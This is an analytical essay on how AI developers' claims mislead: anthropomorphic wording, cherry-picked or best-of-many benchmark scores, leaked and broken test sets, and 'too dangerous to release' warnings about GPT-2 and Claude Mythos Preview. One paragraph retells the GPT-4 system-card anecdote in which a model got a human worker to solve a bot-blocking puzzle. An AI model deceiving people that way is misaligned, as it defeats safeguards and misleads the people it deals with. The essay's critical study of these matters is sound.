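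In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied opinions about AI in general. They paid Americans to read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace human experts. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained.

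The wording made little or no difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other. The evidence for language models alone was less clear. It favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on one, people's views on whether AI will match human teachers.

Inattentive readers could have produced the same result, so the researchers gave 97 of the participants articles about the dangers of AI instead. Afterwards, these readers had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had really changed than if they hadn't (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). One reading can evidently change people's minds, but what the articles said about AI affected them much more than humanlike verbs did.

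*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect, using a stronger message. The researchers assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and a second study with 604 people reproduced the effect nine months later.

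Believing that a model has more of a mind didn't lead people to trust it more. Viewers of the companion video rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 among viewers of the tool video. On these figures, a company that wants customers to rely on its model's answers would do better to call it a tool, although Gebru told The Guardian in May 2026 that people who talk about these systems as conscious are "doing marketing for these companies". In the second study, people who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

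These results weaken the case against single words like "hallucinate", though years of repetition may have effects that one session doesn't. They don't weaken the case against OpenAI's "PhD-level expert in anything" or Google's video, because both made substantial claims about what a product could do. None of the three experiments tested a real launch post or measured what people would expect of a particular model after reading one.

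### When the words fit

Developers can reply that the usual words are convenient and the alternatives are worse. LaCroix and his colleagues offer a table of literal replacements, in which "agent" becomes "model wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy". Few people would read a page written this way. LaCroix and his colleagues mean the table for communicating with non-specialists, and they accept that shorthand is sometimes unavoidable and that borrowed words can help science. Psychologists' work on learning from rewards influenced computer algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain how dopamine neurons behave.

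Literal descriptions can also be wrong. The table defines hallucination as output that diverges from the training distribution, but elsewhere the paper says that an invented citation is a likely sequence given that distribution. The second description is better and almost contradicts the first. The table also says that a model doesn't access its own internal states when it describes them. A glossary shouldn't present this as settled, because researchers have been testing it, for instance by checking whether a model can report facts about its own behaviour that a stronger model can't recover from the same training data.

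*Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott as saying that a programmer who used such a name was begging the question "until proven innocent", so evidence could justify the name. Mathematicians can check Astra's proof about prime numbers step by step, and "reasoning" is a fair word for producing it, whatever happens inside the model. The technical meaning of "reasoning", which covers only the text that a model writes before it answers, may be more misleading here. Astra still did very well on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none", so by that definition it worked out their rules with almost no reasoning.

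## Benchmark scores in launch announcements

Developers make several choices that can each raise the headline score in a launch post without anyone publishing a false number, even though a test score seems harder to exaggerate than a phrase like "PhD-level expert". They decide which tests to report, which version of the model to test, what harness and budget to use, and which rivals to put in the table. A model's score also rises if its training data included the test questions, which can happen without the developer noticing.

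Some of these differences are legitimate. Every tester has to choose a harness, and two careful testers may choose differently. A setup is fair if the developer discloses it, uses it for every model in the table, and tests something customers can get. A score misleads if readers will take it as a measure of the product on sale, or of its lead over a rival, and the setup doesn't support that reading.

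### Which results reach the table

Two equally good models tested on twenty benchmarks might each lead on ten by luck. If each company publishes only the ten tests its model won, both tables will be accurate, but each will show a different model winning every test.

Developers can also write their own tests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it highlighted results from BioMysteryBench, its own biology benchmark. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites this as an example of how developers control the evidence about their models. A company may have good reasons to write a test, since public ones quickly stop being useful, but it then chooses the questions and decides what counts as a good answer. Outsiders can't see unpublished results, so they don't know how often developers drop poor ones. Developers don't drop all of them, since OpenAI and Anthropic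 both publish rows in which a competitor wins.

A launch table also reports a single measurement of performance that varies over time. In the second half of August 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues gave leading models the same roughly 100 everyday tasks once a day. The top three, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, frequently swapped places, so a company could have claimed first place for any of them, depending on the day it tested.

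### The best of 27

Developers often finish training with several variants of a model and must choose one to release. If the variants are equally good, publishing the highest score among them overstates the model's performance, just as publishing the best of several runs does. The table shows by how much, assuming scores follow a bell curve around the true level with standard deviation σ.

| Variants tested | Expected height of the best score above the true level |
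|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

The chance that all 27 variants would score below their true level is about 1 in 134 million. If the standard deviation of the scores is 10 points, the best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high. A rival model that is really 15 points better but is submitted only once will then finish behind about two times in three.

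This matters most on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 15 points above should win about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million Arena contests. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and could then publish only the rating of the one they preferred. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Meta tested 27, plus another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, shortly before it launched Llama 4.

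### Llama 4

Meta's launch announcement in April 2025 said that Llama 4 Maverick offered a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio with an experimental chat version" scoring 1417 on the Arena. This claim paired the cost of the Maverick model that anyone could download with the score of a variant that Meta had not released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the announcement on his blog.

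After people complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. The variant wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable Maverick, which finished behind several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

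Meta replied that it experiments with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena's rules didn't forbid customised models and that this one had "Experimental" in its name. But it adds that Meta never told readers the result didn't apply to the model they could download. Meta's disclosure was accurate but left a false impression, because a developer choosing a model for its price would reasonably have assumed that the score and the price belonged to the same model.

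Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, no single model had earned all the scores in the launch table.

### How much the choice of variant is worth

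To measure the effect of repeated submissions, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* dismisses this 17-point gap as noise because the two margins of error overlap. Noise could explain the gap. Each margin was about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that picks the best of many variants is exploiting this noise, so the reply doesn't answer the complaint. The best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 20 points above the model's true score.

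The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the reported gain is about 100 points from testing ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. If scores are normally distributed, those gains imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, both far larger than the Arena's margins of error suggest. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and its own analysis puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The evidence therefore suggests that luck alone adds 10 or 20 points, which is enough to pass several competitors but not to turn a mediocre model into a leader.

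Larger gains require variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a bigger Aya model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and chance is a less likely explanation for a gap that large. LMArena says a good benchmark should help a company find its best version. That is a good answer if the company's customers want the same things as Arena voters and the company releases that version, but Meta didn't release its high-scoring one.

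LMArena also says that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, because luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones. This protects people who look at the leaderboard a few months later. But the company quotes the first-day score in its launch post, when the bias is largest, and reporters don't update their coverage later. LMArena partly conceded the point by promising to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes, if the company tested more than ten variants at once.

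Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending its own product, and noted that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models there in 2025. It also denied favouring large companies, saying it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and any developer could use it. Singh and colleagues saw no academic lab doing so and suspect that only some developers knew they could. Willison thought LMArena's first replies avoided the main issue, which is that the unpublished scores would have shown everyone how good a company's models usually are.

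### Harness and budget

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Most rivals scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

Epoch AI lists several possible causes of the difference in an explanation that GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or allowed the model more computing for each problem. It may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The model that OpenAI tested in December was also a prerelease version. No outsider can tell how much each of these contributed. Epoch AI had the same difficulty when its results for a smaller model, o3-mini, differed from OpenAI's. "We lack full insight into their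 methods," it wrote in a comment quoted in the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

OpenAI hadn't hidden the difference. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used an unusually large amount of computation on each problem. Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's 10%. The 25% was reasonable evidence of what OpenAI's researchers could do with a lot of compute. But most of the coverage led with that number, and it misled people who took it as a forecast of what they would get when o3 went on sale.

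The gap looked worse because OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about its relationship with OpenAI. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI doesn't list such training among the likely causes of the gap.

Models soon improved enough at mathematics to disprove anyone who had taken the gap as proof of hype. Epoch AI puts the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, a writer who was more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted 32% for the end of that year. He finds that company leaders' forecasts over 18 months were only a little too optimistic, while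 nearly everyone else expected too little progress. A company can therefore overstate what its current model does and still be roughly right about where the technology is going.

The choice of harness still affected scores in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. As with GPT-6 Astra, the higher score is a fair guide for customers who use OpenAI's features.

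### Which rivals, and on what terms

The same result becomes misleading next to a competitor's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, according to Mowshowitz. A table with 100% for Astra and 79% for Fable would show OpenAI well ahead, but Fable led by almost nine points on the setup that both models used. That doesn't prove Fable is better, since nobody knows how much a harness designed for it would add to its score. A fair table would give the standard score for both models and label any scores from special setups.

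At its Gemini launch in December 2023, Google compared scores obtained by different methods. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its table showed 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini had produced 32 lines of reasoning for each question before settling on an answer, while GPT-4 had used a simpler method, a prompt with five worked examples. The launch table labelled the methods but did not show both models' results under each one. Those results were in Google's technical report, where Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 lines of reasoning and GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with the simpler prompt.

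Scores can differ even when testers describe their method the same way. Google reported that a smaller model, Gemini Pro, scored 71.8% on MMLU with five worked examples. Outside researchers who also used five examples got 65.2%, as Cummins-Mburu and colleagues note. Testers who use five examples can still differ in which examples they choose, what instructions they include and how they extract an answer from the model's text.

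### Missing settings

Readers need to know how each tester ran a test to tell a legitimate difference between scores from a misleading one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether they came with the minimum information needed to repeat them. For ordinary tests, this meant only two settings, the maximum length of the model's output and the "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

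In their worked example, GPT-5, they found 213 documented results, of which 202 (95%) lacked at least one of the two settings. Most of these gaps were the fault of independent testers and leaderboards, since only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI. OpenAI also doesn't let outside users set GPT-5's temperature, so leaving that setting out is less serious.

Three organisations published results for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. That is a range from about 77 failed problems to five or six. Someone who sees only one of these scores can't tell whether the model has nearly mastered the test.

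Developers disclose less than outsiders about their benchmark settings. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations, though, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in just over half of the 181 groups.

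Some of that disagreement may come from the collection itself. For example, it gives Llama 3.2's score on a harder version of MMLU as 20.9% from one source and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models, and the researchers warn that their matching can make such mistakes. They also report how far scores differ but not whose are higher, so their figures can't test the critics' claim that developers' errors lean towards overstatement.

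The people who design benchmarks share some of the blame. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports that used different harnesses and gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same coding test. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't decide which to cite. They then rated twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described its own tests. Eight papers on agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, averaged 0.38, and none disclosed what its runs cost. Four papers on older, simpler tests averaged 0.66. One person did all the rating, so the exact figures are rough.

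### Leaked answers and broken tests

SWE-bench became the standard coding test in launch announcements because its tasks come from real software work. Each task gives the model a bug report or request from a public software project, along with the code as it stood at the time. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers remove faulty tasks and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

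OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

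These flaws make models look worse than they are because good work gets rejected. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the total, are flawed, so a model with no exposure to the answers should struggle to score much above 84%. Any further gains would likely come mainly from information about what the hidden tests require. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI found evidence that models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks or solutions before being tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the software's developers had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task on the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of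 at least some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of one task, reproduced its description and the original fix, including the line numbers.

Because the tasks come from public websites, one would expect models to remember some of them even if no company cheated. OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Its evidence shows that models remember some tasks, but not how many points this adds, so nobody can correct the old scores. OpenAI also had something to gain from dropping the benchmark, because Anthropic held the record of 80.9%. Still, its clearest evidence concerned its own model, and it had helped create the benchmark and used it in its own launches.

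OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete repairs pass. If they all rejected good answers instead, a model without inside knowledge could not reach 80.3%. Readers can't tell from the total score whether the errors raise or lower it overall.

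A company can also train a model to do well on a benchmark without seeing its questions in advance. Companies with models on Chatbot Arena collect the questions that visitors ask those models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They also trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. The version trained on 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9% on a related test, ArenaHard, compared with 23.5% for the version trained on none, but it did little better on other kinds of task. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish how people would vote. The objection is fair, but the experiment shows that a model can improve a lot at one style of test without becoming much better in general.

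### What the score is a score of

A benchmark may not measure what it is named for, even if the test is clean and the setup is fully described. Researchers call this the problem of construct validity. A test of "reasoning" lacks construct validity if models can do as well by spotting patterns in how people write wrong answers as by reasoning.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean, Ryan Kearns and colleagues used a team of 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found weaknesses throughout, from vague definitions of the ability being tested to tasks that the designers chose for convenience. Many benchmarks are meant to measure qualities that have no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. When a developer reports such a score under "reasoning" or "safety" in a launch post, it adopts the benchmark designer's definition, usually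 without mentioning it.

Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review came with error estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. These matter when scores are close, as they often are in launch tables, where companies print the higher score in bold. On a test with 500 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 80% will usually score between 76.5% and 83.5%, depending on which tasks were included. A one-point lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

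The review doesn't show that benchmark scores are meaningless. A jump from 2% to 94% on FrontierMath is too large for noise or a slightly loose definition to explain. The weaknesses matter most when a company uses a small difference to claim first place, or a narrow test to claim a broad ability. GPT-4's bar exam score is an example of the second, since Cummins-Mburu and colleagues note that the exam doesn't resemble lawyers' daily work.

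### From the score to the job

A direct way to find out whether coding scores carry over to real work is to give programmers the models and time them, as METR did in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time.

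The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. After the study, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The models' coding scores may still have been accurate despite this result. SWE-bench measures whether a model can produce a repair that passes the tests, while these developers needed code that met the unwritten standards of a large project they knew well. They spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers, and checking and correcting the output, none of which the benchmark counts. Experts working on familiar code probably also gain less from help than newcomers do. The study is small and covers only one kind of work, but within those limits it is strong evidence that a model can score well on isolated tasks without saving its users time.

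Launch posts often quote early customers on how much faster they now work. If experienced developers can misjudge, as these did, whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on tasks they have just finished, such testimonials are poor evidence, even when sincere.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first study now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

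METR thinks the true benefit was larger, because the experiment had become hard to run. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them unaided. AI would probably have helped most with these tasks, so leaving them out lowers the estimated benefit. METR therefore treated its numbers as weak evidence and began redesigning the study.

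## Claims that a model is too dangerous to release

Developers sometimes announce a model but withhold it, on the grounds that people could do serious harm with it. Most outsiders then can't run the model to check its benchmark scores, so they depend on the developer's word for both its abilities and its dangers. Critics say that such warnings work as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful.

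In 2019 OpenAI warned that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but offered little evidence. Anthropic gave the same warning about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 with much more evidence, some of which outsiders have since checked.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible English. The company said it would not release the full model because of concerns about malicious uses, such as mass-producing misleading news articles. It released a much smaller version at first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November.

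OpenAI has since concluded that it was too careful with GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. OpenAI explains that it used to expect human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap, so it thought the only way to prepare was to practise on weak systems. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a harsher version of the passage, which calls the caution "disproportionate", so OpenAI seems to have reworded it at some point.

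Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). He had worked on the GPT-2 release, and he argued that publishing the model in stages was already the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommends.

The fears about GPT-2 were overblown, and OpenAI more or less admits it. But in 2019 nobody had a good way to measure the danger, and the nine-month delay did the public little harm. Mowshowitz warns against concluding only that OpenAI looked silly, because someone who doesn't know exactly why the decision was a mistake can't tell when the same decision would be right.

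### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning was about software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system, steal data or make it crash. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

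The announcement gave three examples of what Mythos Preview had found. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The third was a group of several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Developers had already fixed all of these flaws.

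Anthropic said it did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their code before attackers had similar tools. It promised up to $100 million of free use. It aimed to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

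In May, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, yet had strong enough safeguards. On June 2, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and repeated that Anthropic had not yet developed such safeguards. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, and its launch post said the safeguards were "now robust enough".

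The last two statements are a week apart and hard to reconcile. Anthropic later said it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the safeguards must have existed in some form on June 2. Perhaps the decisive test results arrived between the two statements. Anthropic had said in May that a release would come in the near future, but someone who read only the June 2 post would not have expected one within days.

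The public release was also restricted. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Existing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. If the classifiers worked, the abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous in April were therefore still unavailable to the public in June.

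On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and a second model for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic played down the danger, saying that the evidence it had seen involved a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Anthropic promised in return to let federal agencies test its most advanced models before release.

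### The case that the warning was marketing

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sums up the pattern as "Scare, hype, release." He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, went on to Anthropic, and that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos warning. The timing of the June release fits his suspicion, since it came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

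Other critics describe how such a warning could benefit a company. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that even warnings of human extinction advertise the technology's power. Bender, who called the warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", also thinks they distract from present harms. In her paraphrase, quoted by the Tech Policy Lab, companies say "look over here" so that people ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that fear makes the companies look like the only ones who can protect the public.

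A frightening story can also mislead by leaving things out. Quanta Magazine (2026) cites a much-repeated anecdote about GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI's system card told the story without mentioning the testers' prompts and interventions, so readers pictured a model that had thought up the trick and carried it out by itself.

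These arguments establish a motive, but they don't show that a warning is false. A fire-alarm salesman profits from warnings about fire even when they are true. Anthropic also had financial reasons not to warn that its products were dangerous. It gave up months of sales to the public, and the June order showed that a reputation for dangerous products could cost it much more. Fortune (2026) reported that the order could put investors off the share sale.

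In June, two months after the Mythos announcement, the government imposed the first US export controls ever applied directly to an AI model. This counts against another common argument, that talk of danger keeps regulators away. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published that argument in an article that begins with the Mythos announcement. A weaker form of it is still plausible, since Anthropic came out of the dispute helping to write industry standards with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

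Heidy Khlaaf told The Observer, in remarks collected by the AI Now Institute, that Anthropic had published no rates of false positives (reports of flaws that aren't real) and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She also told The Guardian that the limited release prevented independent experts from evaluating the claims. These criticisms don't depend on Anthropic's motives. They were broadly right when she made them in April, and they give a list of things to check.

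*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, raised the same doubt about false alarms. At that point, the only published figure was that security contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Schneier and Lie compared the announcement to a highlight reel and asked for the full results. They still saw the decision to withhold the model as "evidence of seriousness". On the day the restriction was announced, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with it in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

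### Whether Anthropic was short of computers

Anthropic always said that it limited the release because its safeguards were too weak. A rival explanation is that the company lacked the computing capacity to offer such a large model to everyone.

Some circumstantial evidence points to a shortage of chips. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. A company with too few chips might well wait until it had a cheaper model. At the Fable launch, Anthropic told subscribers that it would remove the model from their plans after two weeks and restore it "when sufficient capacity allows".

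But a shortage doesn't explain the classifiers. They sort requests by subject, and sending fewer than 5% of sessions to a smaller model saves little computing. Customers also complained that the classifiers blocked harmless work. Anthropic had little reason to put up with these complaints unless it believed, or wanted the government to believe, that the hacking abilities were dangerous. Capacity may have influenced when the model was released, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

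### Simulated attacks

The best outside evidence about the model's abilities comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to the model. The institute first tested it with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

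Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack involves many steps in sequence. The institute therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and it estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

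A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. That is double the earlier version's rate, but with so few attempts, luck alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. A second simulation, of an industrial control system, gives better evidence of progress, because the earlier version never completed it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

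The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is a serious finding because many organisations have weak defences, but it doesn't show that the model can break into every system.

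Anthropic's most striking test result has similar limits. Its researchers took 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages, and gave each model five attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that the test left out the browser's other defences and that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it. Marcus had already noted the missing defences in April, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. Schneier and Lie, who are otherwise cautious, described the result as 181 usable attacks, but it was 181 successful attempts on 50 flaws.

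XBOW, a company that sells security testing, had ten experts try Mythos Preview and called it "a major advance". The model was especially good at reading source code and much weaker at judgements such as whether a command was safe to run. XBOW also found that giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well as using Mythos Preview, or better, for less money. On this evidence, Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals by months at most.

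The most dramatic claim about the model came from outside Anthropic. In June, Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces how social media users turned this into a report that the model had hacked the National Security Agency. Warner was describing an exercise in which the agency reportedly used Mythos to test its own networks. The journalist who had quoted him in The Economist said he should have added caveats and that people shouldn't take the remark literally. The agency has published nothing about the exercise, so outsiders can't evaluate it.

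Some of the criticism was wrong too. One popular article claimed that an older model, not Mythos Preview, had found "the Linux kernel bug", and The Register repeated the claim. The forum user BigSneakyDuck checked Anthropic's technical post and showed that Mythos Preview had found several flaws in Linux, and that the critic had misread a blog post about a different discovery.

### What happened when people checked the flaws

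The people who maintain a piece of open-source software are well placed to judge whether a reported flaw in it matters. Their experiences with Mythos Preview varied greatly.

By Anthropic's account, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But the model found little in curl, a program that transfers data and runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in his summary of a curl conference (2026) that the model's first scan had found a single low-severity problem. According to an unsigned *Q&A* about his review, the scan had reported five vulnerabilities, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug with no security consequences, and one was real.

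The same scanner can do very well on one program and badly on another. Suppose it flags 80% of flawed functions and mistakenly flags 0.1% of sound ones. In a program of 10,000 functions, 500 of them flawed, it will raise about 400 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms will be correct. In a program of the same size with only five flawed functions, it will raise four correct alarms and again about 10 false ones, so only 29% will be correct. Stenberg says countless people have told him that curl is among the most scrutinised code in the world. If so, even a good scanner would probably do poorly on it.

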